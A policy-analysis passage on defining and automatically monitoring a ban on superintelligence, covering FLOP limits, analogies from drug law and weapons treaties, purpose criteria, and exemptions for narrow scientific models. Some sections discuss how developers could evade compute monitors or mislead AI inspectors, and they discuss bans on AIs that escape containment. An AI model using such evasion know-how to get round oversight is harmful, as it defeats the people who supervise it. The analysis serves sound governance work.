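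The word "generally" allowed the definition to cover models trained in other ways, but the parameter count became a weakness. DeepSeek released R1 along with smaller models distilled from it. According to DeepSeek, the version with 7 billion parameters solved more than half the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition, while GPT-4o, a far larger general-purpose model from OpenAI, solved fewer than a tenth. Mathematical skill isn't a security risk in itself, but if developers could distil a dangerous skill equally well, the resulting model would have been too small for the definition. This was never tested under the order, because President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1.

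The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, included an annex that defined AI by listing methods, namely machine learning, logic-based approaches and statistical approaches, including search and optimisation. Critics objected that this covered a great deal of ordinary software. The draft also sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use, so it had no category for a model that people could use for almost anything. Legislators added one during the negotiations, which were still going on when ChatGPT appeared.

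The final Act dropped the annex. Its definition of a general-purpose model depends on whether the model "displays significant generality", and mentions self-supervision only as an example. California's SB 53 covers models trained on a broad dataset, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. It doesn't mention self-supervision or parameters. These definitions are more likely to still apply if developers change methods, but a monitor would need further instructions to apply them.

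### Lessons from drug law

Drug law has dealt with a similar problem for much longer. When a government bans a drug, chemists can alter the molecule slightly and sell the result legally. The simplest response is to list every banned substance by name. A laboratory can identify a listed substance with little dispute, but the list always lags behind the new substances. In 2014, the European Union's drugs agency was recording about two new ones a week.

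A generic definition bans a basic chemical structure together with specified variations on it. Britain used one in April 2010 to ban mephedrone, a stimulant, and its relatives. Sellers switched to naphyrone, which has a double ring of atoms where the definition required a single one, and the government had to ban that in July. The government also introduced a generic definition of synthetic cannabinoids in 2009, then extended it to a second generation of the drugs in 2013 and a third in 2016. The 2016 wording also covered compounds that medical researchers were using, so the government narrowed it in 2019. Generic definitions were still an improvement because each one banned many possible drugs at once. "Gradient-based or other search/learning methods" similarly covers a large family of techniques, but a developer can avoid the definition by not using a neural network.

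The United States tried a looser test in the Federal Analogue Act of 1986. The Act treats a substance meant for human consumption as a banned drug if its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of one of the most strictly controlled drugs and it has, or the seller claims it has, a similar effect. Sellers responded by labelling their products as bath salts or incense and "not for human consumption". In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal judge found the Act too vague to apply to a drug called AET, partly because chemists had no agreed method for deciding whether two structures were similar. Courts have generally upheld the Act since, without supplying such a method.

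Software can score how similar two molecules are, but the score depends on which features it compares. A monitor that checked for training methods "substantially similar" to a forbidden one would have the same problem. A small change to a program's code can greatly change how it learns, and two programs can do the same calculations without sharing any code.

Britain went furthest with the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016, which bans the supply of anything that affects a person's mental state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. That definition would cover coffee and beer, so the Act exempts caffeine, alcohol, nicotine, food and medicines. It works rather like a whitelist, since a new drug is illegal to supply from the day it is invented.

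The Home Office's 2018 review of the Act found that it had largely ended open sales. More than 300 shops had closed or stopped selling the drugs, and use had fallen among the general population. But the Act was much less effective at stopping people who were already prepared to break the law. Street dealers took over some of the trade, and chemists kept developing new substances. Homeless people kept using synthetic cannabinoids, and some users may have switched to other harmful drugs.

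The exemptions also caused confusion. Two prosecutions over nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, collapsed in 2017 because the gas is a medical anaesthetic and medicines are exempt. The Court of Appeal soon ruled that canisters sold for recreation weren't exempt, but in 2023 the government banned the gas by name under the older drugs law, so the broad definition hadn't removed the need to list specific drugs.

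Large training projects are more like shops than street dealers, because they need buildings, electricity and chips that governments can find. A broad ban might therefore work well against them but badly against a small group using a new method on ordinary computers. Drug regulators can also wait to learn about a new substance from the first people it harms, and ban it some months later. A ban on superintelligence can't rely on this, which is the best argument for whitelisting methods even though it would hinder harmless research.

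### Defining AI by its properties

Some proposals define forbidden AI by its properties instead of its ingredients, as the Psychoactive Substances Act does for drugs. *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from Miotti's group ControlAI, aims to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years by meeting four conditions. The plan would ban AIs that improve other AIs, AIs that can break out of their environment, and AIs whose capabilities nobody can bound in advance. Developers would also have to limit general intelligence so that no system becomes superhuman at general tasks.

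*Keep the Future Human* uses three properties:

- An AI has strong autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or if somebody could easily make it do so. Self-driving cars and trading bots qualify, but GPT-4 doesn't.
- It has strong generality if it can do many kinds of task that nobody specifically trained it for, and can learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies, but AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, doesn't.
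- It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, or across a broad range of tasks if it is a general model. AlphaFold and o3 qualify, but GPT-4 doesn't.

Aguirre believes that the most acute risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. An expert system that only answers narrow questions is easier to control than one that can also act on its own in any field.

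A monitor could observe something relevant to most of these properties, but in each case it would miss part of what matters:

| Property | What a monitor could observe | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | How long a system works without human input, and which tools it can use | A passive model that somebody could easily make autonomous |
| Generality | Scores on tasks that were not in the training data | Tasks that nobody thought to test |
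| Intelligence | Scores compared with those of human experts | Skills that testers fail to bring out |
| Improving other AIs | One model's output in another's training data, or automated changes to training code | Advice that a researcher reads and then types in |
| Breaking out | Successful escapes from an isolated test environment | Weaknesses that exist only in real computer systems |
| Lack of known bounds | Whether the developer has submitted a justification | Whether the justification is correct |

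The ban on AIs improving AIs would cover common practices, though it seems at first to be the easiest to enforce because much of the evidence is in the training data and code. *Keep the Future Human* notes that companies train their leading general models partly on feedback from other AI systems. In the online discussion of *A Narrow Path*, one critic argued that the ban would either be too unpopular to implement or, if governments weakened it, do little good. ControlAI replied that it applied only to "found systems", meaning AI that developers find through mathematical optimisation rather than software that people write. This would exempt most software, but another commenter pointed out that ChatGPT and nearly all other useful AI would still count as found systems, since optimisation sets their parameters.

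"Found system" is a good term for a monitor to apply because the training code shows whether an optimiser chose the parameters, and the definition doesn't depend on a particular architecture. It also covers evolved computer code, which the MIRI definition of a training run leaves out. But it doesn't distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones, so the ban relies mostly on the word "improving" to separate them. A monitor that applies that word literally might report a violation when an AI finds a spelling mistake in another model's training data.

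Autonomy is probably the hardest property to define, because it depends so much on the software around the model. Aguirre gives GPT-4 as an example of a model without strong autonomy, but in 2023 a program called AutoGPT had GPT-4 set its own subtasks and carry them out in a loop. It often got stuck, so GPT-4 may still lack strong autonomy, but the classification depends on how well such a program has to work and what counts as "easily" making a model autonomous. Aguirre also warns that greatly increasing any one of the three properties tends to increase the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable AI that nobody could easily make autonomous.

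His examples also lead to an odd result. He classes GPT-4 as strong only in generality, but MuZero, a 2019 DeepMind program that learned to play board games and Atari games, as strong in both generality and intelligence. Under the proposed tiers of regulation, a developer would therefore have to register before training MuZero but not before training GPT-4. Few people would consider MuZero the more dangerous of the two, and an official could make an exception, but an automated monitor would apply the tiers as written.

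Aguirre bases his absolute prohibition on the amount of computation rather than on the three properties. He says that definitions of prohibited development should be "as crisp as possible", and that hard lines are more difficult to draw for AGI. The prohibition begins at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP of training or 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second of inference. Below those limits, a system that combines all three properties needs official approval before training, and its developer is liable for any harm it does, even if the developer is not at fault.

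A developer can escape the stricter liability by making a documented case that the system is weak, narrow or passive, provided an agency or accredited auditor accepts it. An automated monitor could use the same arrangement by stopping any large run without a valid certificate and letting people decide whether the system is really narrow. A machine can check certificates reliably, but the protection would be limited by the quality of the auditors who issue them.

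## Whether purpose should count

Suppose two laboratories rent the same chips, download the same model and run the same reinforcement-learning code. One rewards the model for spotting errors in medical records, and the other rewards it for designing better ways to train AI. A limit on FLOP or a whitelist of methods would treat the two runs alike. A drafter trying to stop only the second run may therefore want to write the developer's purpose into the definition.

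A monitor can't measure purpose, so the definition has to name something observable that indicates it. Weapons treaties have had to do this for decades.

### Toxic chemicals and their quantities

Chlorine killed soldiers in the First World War and now disinfects drinking water, so no treaty could simply ban it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, instead uses what lawyers call the general-purpose criterion. Article II treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose. The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

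The treaty's permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. The treaty doesn't list forbidden purposes, as OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* points out, so any purpose outside the permitted list makes the chemical a weapon. The treaty's schedules of named chemicals only help inspectors decide what to check. According to The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*, the purpose criterion is meant to cover future chemicals too.

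Purpose alone can change a substance's legal status. Police may use tear gas against rioters, but an army that uses the same canister as a method of warfare is using a chemical weapon, and no sensor on the canister could detect the difference.

The condition about quantities gives inspectors something to measure. For example, a few grams of nerve agent would be consistent with testing gas masks, which is a permitted protective purpose. If a laboratory held several tonnes, the stock would count as a weapon regardless of the purpose its director claimed.

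The treaty turns this idea into fixed numbers in its definition of a chemical weapons production facility. The definition excludes plants that can make less than 1 tonne of the relevant chemical a year. It also excludes plants where the chemical is an unavoidable by-product and makes up no more than 3 per cent of the output, provided that inspectors have access. The 1-tonne test uses the plant's capacity, so an inspector can apply it without knowing what the owner plans to make.

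The quantity of a chemical is good evidence of its purpose only when legitimate users need very little of it. A waterworks may store tonnes of chlorine, so investigators of a chlorine attack have to establish how someone used the chemical. Even under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments can't always agree on whether a programme is defensive or offensive, according to *Chemical Warfare Agents*, an entry by the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction.

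The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 relies less on intent. It bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that no peaceful purpose could justify, so an inspector can judge a stock by its possible uses instead of its owner's intent. But a few vials of germs can grow into a large stock within weeks, so a small quantity is weak evidence of innocence. Having only a few copies of an AI model is also weak evidence, because models are easy to copy.

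A drafter could adapt the chemical criterion by prohibiting large training runs unless the developer has a permitted purpose and the computation fits it. For example, a developer might say that a model is for transcribing Welsh. If similar models took 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, the developer would have to explain a plan to use 5×10<sup>23</sup>. A monitor could make this comparison with a table of how much computation each purpose requires. But the table would go out of date as algorithms improved, and it could have no sensible entry for "general assistant", because a developer can always claim that more computation would make a better assistant.

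### Presuming the aim

Superintelligence also differs from chemical weapons in that a company could create it by accident while trying to build a better assistant. Scher and colleagues make a similar point about the treaty on blinding lasers, which bans weapons "specifically designed" to blind people but doesn't stop anyone from making one unintentionally. Article I of their draft therefore prohibits activities that "materially advance toward ASI" as well as attempts to create it.

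The draft still needs a way to establish that somebody is attempting to create ASI. Under Article II, AI development "shall be assumed" to have that aim if it violates the limits in Article IV and the coalition's technical agency hasn't explicitly authorised it. A monitor could check both conditions by comparing a FLOP count with a register of approvals.

| Training run | Result under the presumption |
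|---|---|
| 3×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for a medical model, with special authorisation | No presumed aim |
| The same run without authorisation | The developer is presumed to be seeking ASI |
| 5×10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which the developer forgot to report | Unclear |
| 5×10<sup>21</sup> FLOP by a developer who openly hopes to create ASI | No presumed aim, though Article I forbids the attempt |

The third case depends on what "limits" means. If it means only the numerical caps, the forgetful developer has broken the reporting rule but isn't presumed to be seeking ASI. If it includes everything Article IV requires, even a university that misses a form is presumed to be seeking ASI. The drafters would have to choose one meaning before a monitor could apply the clause.

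An accuser who alleges an aim must normally produce evidence of it. Under this presumption, the accuser only has to show that the run was unauthorised and too large. The wording "shall be assumed" doesn't settle whether the presumption is conclusive or can be rebutted, like the one in the EU AI Act.

A conclusive presumption would work much like strict liability, under which a person can break the law without intending to, as a speeding driver might. The FLOP caps already work this way. A government that finds a run above the caps must halt it until the technical agency approves it, whatever the developer intended, so a monitor can get such a run stopped without the presumption.

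The presumption matters more for enforcement under Article XII, which allows members to take "Protective Actions" if they have credible evidence of activities aimed at developing ASI. These can include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware. A member that wanted to act would normally have to show the aim, but it could rely on the presumption instead. The action would still have to be necessary and proportionate, and normally a last resort. Even so, a counting error could help to justify a military attack, and strict liability is easiest to defend when the penalty is minor, such as a speeding fine.

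A developer wrongly presumed to be seeking ASI could dispute the facts. The monitor might have overstated the computation by assuming that the chips ran at full capacity, the developer's authorisation might have been missing from the register, or the chips might have been doing something other than training. If the presumption is rebuttable, the developer could also offer evidence of its aim, such as budgets, staff records and plans for the finished model.

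But the developer would have to rely on a government to make the case, because only states can use the dispute procedure in Article XI. The accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours, and if its explanation doesn't settle the matter, the coalition's Executive Council can approve an inspection. The Council also reviews Protective Actions, but the draft doesn't require it to review them before they are taken.

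Proof of a harmless aim should affect the punishment, but it shouldn't be enough to restart the run, because a well-meaning developer could still produce something dangerous. A fairer clause would let the monitor halt the run based on the count, and let the developer rebut the presumption before the human judges who decide on any penalty.

### Research that nobody may do

Training runs at least have a size. An idea doesn't, so a ban on research can't use quantity as evidence of purpose. The chemical treaty is little help here because it lists research as a permitted purpose. Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts four kinds of research:

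- better methods of training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computation needed
- methods of training AI across unmonitored sites, or of evading the FLOP limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A Research Controls division would classify each restricted activity as either prohibited or controlled (allowed under monitoring). Members would also have to prevent people from funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, would remain legal if it didn't advance general cognitive abilities.

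Most of these categories depend on what the research would achieve rather than why somebody does it. A scientist who only wants to diagnose cancer could break the rules by finding a way to make all AI training ten times cheaper. That makes sense, because the discovery is equally dangerous whatever the scientist wanted. But nobody can be sure what research will achieve before doing it. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer in 2017, tested it mainly on translation, so officials might have classified the project as permitted work on a specific application.

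Article IX would partly address this problem by requiring each country to provide a secure way to report and contain accidental discoveries. However, it doesn't guarantee immunity for people who report their own discoveries, and without that guarantee many might keep quiet.

Article VIII does depend on intent in one phrase, which restricts training methods "specifically optimized to evade" the computation limits. A developer could write a method that needs little communication between computers either to save money on cables or to hide a training run from inspectors. The code might be identical in both cases, so an inspector would need other evidence, such as a memo explaining why the developer wrote it.

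The draft mostly relies on people to gather such evidence. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who used to do restricted work or who now work in neighbouring fields. They could also track where these people work, and place auditors in organisations whose projects are hard to distinguish from forbidden ones. Software might detect that a dozen people who used to train leading models had joined the same logistics company, but somebody would have to ask them what they were doing there and check whether their accounts agreed.

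People inside a secret project know its purpose, so the draft also tries to make reporting safe for them. It would cancel confidentiality agreements that prevent reporting and offer whistleblowers asylum.

Scher and colleagues think officials could track many of the top researchers because there are few of them. But they estimate that about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and that millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge. Interviews would be least useful against a few unknown people working on a new kind of AI.

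### When AI does the research

Interviewing researchers also becomes less useful when AI systems do much of the work. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems as increasingly integral to research at the leading companies. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher was using AI agents every day, at a daily cost of more than $600 at customer prices. For the tenth of researchers who used them most, the figure was above $7,000.

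A ban on using AI for AI research would cover everyday work at OpenAI. Banning only fully automated research would be too easy to avoid, because a company could have one employee approve the experiments each week and claim that a human was still in charge. A drafter would have to set a limit between these extremes, but there is a continuous range between AI-assisted and fully automated research, with no obvious cutoff.

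The MIRI draft tries to avoid this problem by halting development before AI can automate AI research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than to verify that an existing model isn't doing dangerous research. They thought this limitation was acceptable because the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem able to bring superintelligence much closer.

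*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety for five to seven days. The models improved performance by 97 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. One experiment doesn't show that AI can do all research, but it makes it harder to assume that inference on existing models is harmless.

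The experiment also shows why purpose is hard to use as a criterion. The models were doing safety research, which a ban should probably encourage, but proposing and testing hypotheses is equally useful for making AI more capable. Electricity meters can help distinguish training from inference, but they can't show what a model is working on.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill in the US Congress, would judge models by ability instead of purpose. It would require reports on internal models that have shown, "when unprompted", that they can materially accelerate or automate AI research. A monitor would have to decide what "materially" means. Read literally, "unprompted" would exclude a model that automates research only when told to, which is how people normally use these systems.

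### Limiting the pace instead

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI development. A report by Fist, Khan and colleagues for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes a specific definition of pacing. Experts would set thresholds for automated research that poses severe risks. If a company exceeded one, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power to safety research, protecting society from AI, or making existing AI more widely available.

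The Institute for Progress doesn't propose any numbers, and it doesn't think current automation justifies applying such limits. Its example thresholds include a certain rate of improvement on tests that models haven't saturated, and an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used encryption system. These thresholds don't depend on what the company wants, so a company that hopes to cure cancer would reach them at the same point as one that hopes to build a superintelligence.

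A limit on the pace of AI development is easier for a monitor to apply than a ban by purpose, though it would need reliable tests. Mistakes would also do less damage, because a company would redirect its work instead of shutting down. But a limit on pace can't replace a ban on superintelligence, since a developer could still build it eventually. The Institute for Progress accepts that AI might still improve much faster under its plan than it does now.

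Purpose also matters once a company crosses the threshold, because somebody must check that the company has moved its chips to safety research. This is hard because the same experiment might make a model both safer and more capable. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for instance, also makes it a better research assistant. The Institute for Progress considers a rule that would allow reinforcement learning only if it aims to make models better aligned with human intentions, and warns that such a rule "may be impossible to verify in principle".

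### Reading purpose from code and messages

A monitor built on a language model could still look for signs of purpose in the training code, which would show what the developer rewards, and in the data, which would show what tasks the model is trained on. This might be enough to distinguish the two laboratories, because rewards for designing training methods look different from rewards for checking medical records. Most cases would be harder. For example, rewarding a model for writing programs that pass tests would improve both an ordinary coding assistant and an automated AI researcher.

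Messages between staff would sometimes establish a project's purpose, but staff who knew that a monitor was reading their messages could discuss their real plans in person. The monitor would also have to distinguish real plans from jokes, boasts to investors, and messages from safety researchers who often write about superintelligence because they want to prevent it. A developer could even plant text to mislead the monitor.

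The Institute for Progress describes an "AI inspector" that could reduce the loss of privacy. A trusted AI system would examine a developer's confidential material, report only whether the developer had broken the agreement, and then erase its memory. The Institute expects a constant contest between such inspectors and people trying to trick them, and would want other methods to confirm the result. If the inspector erased everything after reporting a violation, the developer couldn't see or challenge the evidence, so the inspector would have to keep at least the passages that led to the accusation.

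An automated inspector would have to read a great deal, even if it retained nothing. To detect forbidden research as well as forbidden training, it would need private messages, unpublished papers and lecture notes, since the MIRI draft also restricts publishing and teaching. Researchers who couldn't predict what it would flag might avoid whole subjects near the boundary, including some safety work. Scher and colleagues hope to verify the research ban by non-invasive means, but acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to track researchers. For example, a government could accuse a critic of secretly working towards superintelligence, and the critic would find it very hard to disprove the charge.

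A monitor could reasonably use signs of purpose to suggest whom inspectors should interview. Those signs alone shouldn't be enough for it to halt a training run that is within the limits, because the developer would have to dispute a machine's guess about someone's intentions rather than a measurement.

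## Exempting narrow AI and scientific computing

The MIRI draft encourages research on drug discovery and climate modelling, but its limit on training runs still applies to that research. A biologist who trains a large enough model of DNA breaks the limit even if the model can't read English. Article IV lets the technical agency authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and "other activities deemed safe". An exception can permit a supervised run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or create a presumption that the agency will approve a run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. The United States and China can each veto an exception. Officials could judge case by case whether an activity is "safe", but an automated monitor would need a test for it.

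### What lies near the limit

Some biology models already exceed the training limit in the MIRI draft, so nobody could train them under it without an exception. One is Evo 2, a genome model trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues estimate that its training took 2.25×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and that training the protein model ESM3 took 1.07×10<sup>24</sup>. Basecamp Research reports 1.95×10<sup>24</sup> for the largest of its EDEN genome models. Evo 2 used about 150 times as much computation as AlphaFold, according to Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes*.

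| Model | Subject | Training FLOP | Under the MIRI limits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, large version | Genomes | 2.25×10<sup>24</sup> | Banned | Brixi and colleagues |
| EDEN, largest version | Genomes | 1.95×10<sup>24</sup> | Banned | Basecamp Research |
| Qwen3-8B | General language | 1.7×10<sup>24</sup> | Banned | *ÜberWeb* |
| ESM3, largest version | Proteins | 1.07×10<sup>24</sup> | Banned | Brixi and colleagues |
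| Qwen3-4B | General language | 8.6×10<sup>23</sup> | Needs approval | *ÜberWeb* |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Proteins | 6×10<sup>23</sup> | Needs approval | Brixi and colleagues |
| Evo 2, small version | Genomes | 9.4×10<sup>22</sup> | Needs approval | Calculated from parameters and tokens |
| AlphaFold | Protein shapes | About 1.5×10<sup>22</sup> | Needs approval | Calculated from the ratio to Evo 2 |

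ESM3 is only 7 per cent over the limit, so its status depends on how the monitor counts compute. Brixi and colleagues list 98 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens for it. The usual formula of six operations per parameter per token gives 4.5×10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, less than half the reported total, probably because 771 billion is the number of distinct tokens and the developers trained on many of them more than once. A monitor that used the dataset size would have classed the run as legal.

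The limit also doesn't separate narrow models from general ones. A developer could get approval for another Qwen3-4B, which can write essays and computer code, but not for another Evo 2, which only handles DNA.

Most scientific models are far smaller. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 biology models, mostly from universities and released since September 2024. The few with known training compute range from 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A model with a billion parameters and a trillion training tokens would take 6×10<sup>21</sup> FLOP to train, which nobody would have to report. Epoch AI thinks a shortage of good data holds biology models back more than a shortage of compute, so a compute limit probably hinders biology less than language modelling. But in Epoch AI's earlier data, training compute for the leading protein language models had been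 rising about 3.7-fold a year since 2021. At that rate, it would grow from 10<sup>23</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in less than two years.

Weather models are near the reporting threshold. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, which forecasts ten days ahead, for about four weeks on 32 TPU v4 chips. Those chips could have performed at most 2.1×10<sup>22</sup> operations, and probably performed about half that. Medical imaging models are usually small, and Scher and colleagues say that their definition of AI shouldn't cover image recognition. Companies rarely publish figures for self-driving or recommendation systems.

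Recommendation systems would be a problem for a monitor that keeps a running total of each model's training compute, because companies constantly retrain them on recent clicks. A retailer that used 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP a day to update its shoe recommendations would pass 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in under three years, even if the system still did nothing else.

### Simulations

The limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations applies only to training runs, so a climate simulation can exceed that number without breaking the limit. The simulation divides the atmosphere and oceans into cells and uses the laws of physics to calculate how each cell changes, which involves no training. The largest supercomputers do more than 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second on 64-bit numbers, so they pass 10<sup>24</sup> in under 12 days. The MIRI draft converts operations to 16-bit equivalents, which would count each 64-bit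 operation as four and cut the time to under three days.

The hardware rules do apply to scientific supercomputers, since the draft lists "every supercomputer" as an example of a covered cluster. The operator would have to declare the machine, accept continuous monitoring, update a register of its chips every 90 days and get approval before moving any of them. If the agency couldn't be confident about what the machine was doing, the operator would have to switch it off. A climate centre could therefore lose the use of its computer even if it had never trained a model. The exceptions in Article IV wouldn't help, because they only cover AI training.

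Exempting supercomputers altogether would be a mistake, because most of the fastest ones use GPUs, which do the low-precision arithmetic of AI training much faster than the high-precision arithmetic of physics. The exemption should cover the simulation and leave the machine under supervision. Article VII offers one way to do this by letting the agency restrict the precision of a machine's arithmetic. An H100 runs about fifteen times more slowly on 64-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones, so a machine restricted to 64 bits could still simulate the climate but would train AI very slowly. But the restriction would also hamper legitimate AI forecasts, such as the one the European weather centre ECMWF has run alongside its physical forecast since 2025.

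Some simulation software also resembles training. Before each forecast, many weather services use gradients to adjust their estimate of the current atmosphere until it fits the observations. The draft's definition of a training run excludes this because it involves no neural network. If drafters widened the definition to include anything an automated search selects, as they might to cover evolved computer code, it would also cover these weather calculations. They could exempt searches whose results are physical quantities, such as the temperature at a given place and time.

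American export controls have tried to distinguish chips by use. The rules of October 2023 exempted chips that the maker hadn't designed or marketed for data centres, if they scored below 4,800 on a performance scale where an H100 scores 15,824. A more powerful gaming chip could go to China only after the seller notified the government. Nvidia soon produced a version of its top gaming chip for China that scored just under 4,800. The government included a performance limit because buyers can put gaming chips to other uses, and a machine could have checked a chip's score but not how its maker had designed or marketed it.

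### Four kinds of exemption

A drafter could exempt a training run based on its field, its training data or the breadth of the finished model's abilities, or let officials decide.

| Basis | Evidence required | Who checks it | Burden on a small laboratory | How a general system could qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field | A description of the product and its users | An official or the field's regulator | A form | The developer builds the product on a general model |
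| Training data | The full dataset, its sources and the starting parameters | Software for public data, inspectors for the rest | Light with public data, heavy with patient records | The developer adds or disguises general text |
| Breadth of abilities | Test results inside and outside the field | Independent testers | Heavy, because someone must design and run the tests | Testers miss an ability, or the model hides it |
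| Prior approval | Code, data, estimated FLOP and a justification | Government inspectors | Heavy, with a wait | Officials misjudge the project or give in to pressure |

Exempting whole fields is the easiest option for applicants and the least safe. In 2024, Waymo researchers described EMMA, an experimental self-driving system built on Google's general model Gemini. An exemption for self-driving could have covered large amounts of further training on Gemini. StarCoder 2, a model for writing code, took only 3.9×10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train, but an exemption for programming tools would also permit some of the models it is most important to ban, because much of AI research consists of writing code.

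A model's field can also justify stricter treatment. Executive Order 14110, for example, set a lower threshold for biology models, 10<sup>23</sup> operations. xTrimoPGLM-100B exceeded it sixfold, according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, and Evo 2 exceeds it more than twentyfold. The order was partly about engineered pathogens, whereas the MIRI draft is about superintelligence, so the same genome model could deserve extra scrutiny under the order and an exemption under the draft. An exemption should therefore name the limit it lifts. A genome model exempt from the FLOP limit would still have to comply with any rules on biological weapons.

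Training data is better evidence of what a model can do. The Evo 2 team excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. The model's predictions about proteins from human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements, and when testers tried to make it design such proteins, the results were effectively random. The model did well on human and bacterial proteins, so excluding the viral genomes seems to have prevented it from learning to predict and design these viral proteins.

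The team also warned that further training on specific tasks might undo this. Under the MIRI draft, anyone could train the large version of Evo 2 on about 41 billion more tokens before reaching the reporting threshold. The conditions of an exemption based on data would also have to apply to later training, including runs otherwise too small to report.

The checker would need to see the data, because the code reveals little. Evo 2 reads DNA as bytes, the units in which computers also store English text, so its software could train on English with little change. *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models* reports that a transformer like Llama, Meta's general language model, scaled best of the several designs the EDEN developers compared. A whitelist of architectures would therefore treat EDEN and Llama alike.

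Software could compare a project's files with public collections such as OpenGenome2, the dataset behind Evo 2. It would need to match whole sequences, because someone could encode English text in the four letters of DNA and pass a check for forbidden characters. Basecamp's data comes from more than a million newly discovered species, so software would have no public copy to compare it with. Human inspectors would have to examine that data instead, and the company might worry about revealing its main commercial advantage to two foreign governments.

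The EU exempts some models above its 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP threshold for general-purpose models because their abilities are narrow. The Commission's guidelines exclude a model that can only transcribe speech, as quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. They also exclude specialised models for weather forecasting and gaming, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. A model below the threshold can still count as general-purpose if it shows "significant generality". *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) criticises the Commission for not defining that term.

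That vagueness would be a bigger problem in a ban, which has to settle the question before there is a model to test. The AI Act's definition also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market (quoted in Open Future, 2025). If a drafter copied that clause into a ban, a company could legally build a superintelligence as long as it kept the system off the market.

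### What "narrow" could mean

If a narrow model is defined as one that can do only a few kinds of task, whether a model qualifies depends on how finely tasks are divided. Evo 2 predicts which human mutations cause disease, which genes a bacterium needs to survive and how quickly RNA decays, and it writes new DNA as long as a small bacterial genome. Brixi and colleagues emphasise its "generalist capabilities", and Epoch AI classes it as "general-purpose", along with the leading language models. But someone outside biology could count all of this as a single task, modelling DNA.

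A more useful definition would be based on whether a model has abilities outside its subject. Current evidence suggests that such abilities depend largely on language. General language models can answer questions about biology, but nobody has reported that a model trained only on DNA can hold a conversation or write software. The Commission's guidelines likewise treat the ability to generate language as a strong sign of generality, according to Freshfields.

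On that basis, a drafter could define a narrow model as one that meets four conditions:

- Its parameters start from random values or from another narrow model.
- Its training data contains no human language or computer code, apart from a fixed list of labels.
- Its output is one declared type of scientific or medical data, such as a protein sequence or a map of rainfall.
- It doesn't choose actions, either in the real world or in a simulated one.

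A monitor could check most of these conditions from the code and data before a run begins. Evo 2, GraphCast and a system that finds tumours in scans should all qualify. Speech transcription wouldn't, and neither would self-driving systems, because they choose actions. The condition on actions is there because a game-playing program can learn to plan without any language. A harmless project that failed one of the conditions could still apply for individual approval.

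The exemption should have its own upper limit, perhaps 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The evidence that scientific data produces only scientific abilities comes from models trained with about 2×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP or less, and nobody knows what a model of DNA would learn with a hundred times as much compute.

However, a narrow model can become part of a broader system. Evo 2 writes DNA but can't control which stretches of it a cell will be able to read. Researchers combined it with Enformer and Borzoi, two models that can predict this but can't write DNA. Evo 2 proposed many short pieces, the other two scored them, and the software kept the best and extended the sequence from there. Enformer and Borzoi predicted that the resulting DNA would have readable regions where the researchers wanted them, including in a pattern that spelled "EVO2" in Morse code.

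General assistants can use narrow models too. Anthropic's *EDEN by Basecamp Research* describes a connector that lets people ask Claude, a general assistant, to design antibiotics with EDEN. EDEN may well be narrow when it is trained, but the combined system isn't, and connecting the two requires no training that would trigger a compute limit. This is probably acceptable for a ban on superintelligence, because a tool for designing antibiotics doesn't help much with AI research. A drafter worried about biological weapons would want a separate rule on which models people may connect.

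### The cost of asking

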